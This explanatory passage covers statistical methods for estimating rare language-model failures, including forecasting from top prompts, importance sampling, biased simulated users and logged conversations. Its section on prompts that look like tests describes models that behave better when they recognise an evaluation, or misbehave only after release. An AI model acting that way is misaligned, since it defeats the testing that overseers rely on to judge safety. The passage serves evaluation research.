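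Forecasts were more accurate when the probabilities were larger. In a test with multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the small sample had a probability above 0.5.

The method needs an accurate elicitation probability for each of the top prompts, which can take thousands of replies per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduced that number by a factor of 10 to 20 with importance sampling, which draws replies from a second distribution. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and keeps shifting effort towards partial replies that look likely to end in the failure.

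However, Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its elicitation probability by several powers of ten. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be of little use for predicting how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently.

### Whose prompts should count?

Jones and colleagues drew both their small sample and their large one from the same prompt generator, so the errors in their estimates don't include any difference between the generator's prompts and those of real users. Importance sampling has a related problem because it needs a value for $p(x)$, the probability that a user will send a particular prompt, which nobody can write down.

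Many testers use a chatbot to simulate users. Its samples tend to lack variety, partly because of the reward training described earlier. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper submitted to the conference ICLR 2026, also traces part of the problem to the people whose ratings developers use in training. It reports that, across 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, they tended to prefer the reply to which a base model assigned the higher probability.

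They model the reward as true quality plus $\alpha$ times the base log-probability, and estimate $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal model is then proportional to

$$p(x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\text{quality}(x)/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.57$ and an illustrative $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent on $p$ is 6.7. If one of two equally good texts has twice the base probability of the other, the tuned model writes the more probable one about 100 times as often.

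This can badly distort a failure rate. In the toy citation example, raising the base probabilities to the power 6.7 increases the share of requests for founding papers from 60% to 99%. The measured rate of invented citations drops from 21% to 10%, even though the model under test is the same.

The paper's remedy is to ask the model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. A chatbot asked repeatedly for a single joke may tell the same one every time, but a list of five has to contain some variety. In creative writing, this method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. It also made simulated conversations about donating to charity more like human ones.

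This should give testers a wider range of prompts, but the stated probabilities can't serve as $q(x)$ because they are part of the text the chatbot writes and need not match how often it would write each answer. In one of the paper's examples, the stated probabilities for five US states add up to 80%.

Using real conversations avoids the need to imitate users. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or from small trials before release, though they acknowledge that use changes over time. OpenAI could make only rough predictions from the real conversations in WildChat, but such conversations are still closer to actual use than ones in which a chatbot plays the user.

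A log of conversations also makes importance sampling possible, because a tester can treat each logged prompt as equally likely. Suppose a log holds a million prompts, and a fast classifier flags 10,000 of them as risky. The tester tries 1,000 flagged prompts and finds 50 failures, then tries 1,000 unflagged prompts and finds none. The estimated failure rate is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. But zero failures in 1,000 tries is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3% among the unflagged prompts, at 95% confidence. The total could be about seven times the estimate, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged prompts.

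### Prompts that look like tests

A model might also behave better when a prompt looks artificial. Suppose it fails on 1% of prompts that look real and 0.1% of those that look artificial. If 80% of the prompts in a test set look artificial, the measured failure rate is 0.28%, less than a third of the rate for real prompts.

Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case, in which a model looks for clues that it is in training and misbehaves only after release. They suggest testing it on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability. The failure might be extremely rare under that distribution, which is one reason ARC wants methods for estimating very low probabilities.

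A model can behave differently in tests only if its input differs, so this problem is partly another case of choosing the wrong prompt distribution $p$. If a tester replays a user's exact conversation, including the hidden instructions and tool results, nothing in the input marks it as a test. Weights can correct for having too many artificial-looking prompts, but only if the test set also contains some that look real.

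*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* found that making single prompts look real isn't enough to make an automated auditor's whole conversations look real. This is evidence about how recognisable the tests are, but it doesn't show how much a model's failure rate changes when it recognises one. Measuring that change would require comparing matched prompts that differ only in how artificial they look.

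### When an adversary chooses the prompt

A failure rate averaged over ordinary users is the wrong measure if somebody is trying to cause the failure. Suppose one prompt always causes the failure, but ordinary users send it only once in a trillion prompts. It adds a negligible $10^{-12}$ to the failure rate. If someone publishes the prompt and copies come to make up one in 10,000 prompts, the rate rises to at least one in 10,000. The earlier estimate may have been accurate, but the distribution of prompts has since changed.

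Wu and Hilton say one reason to care about failures that never appear in training is that an adversary can make rare inputs common. If even one occurrence of a failure would be unacceptable, a developer mainly needs to know whether any prompt an attacker could find will cause it. Searching for the highest-scoring prompt tests this directly, and finding a prompt that causes the failure answers the question.

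Probabilities still matter when attackers have to find a working prompt themselves, because even a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many independent attempts. The relevant $p$ is then the distribution of attackers' attempts. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues apply to attackers who keep drawing from one distribution, but real attackers can learn from each failure and change their approach.

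Jones and colleagues also point out that a search can err either by finding a failure too rare to occur in practice or by missing a failure because it explores the wrong kind of input or stops at a local peak.

A good estimate of a very low probability could also help against attackers. Wu and Hilton propose training a model to reduce the estimated probability of a failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding failing prompts and training on them, as developers already do. An activation-based estimate could in principle reduce failures that no search has found, but it would have to be accurate in cases where nobody has a failing prompt to check it against.
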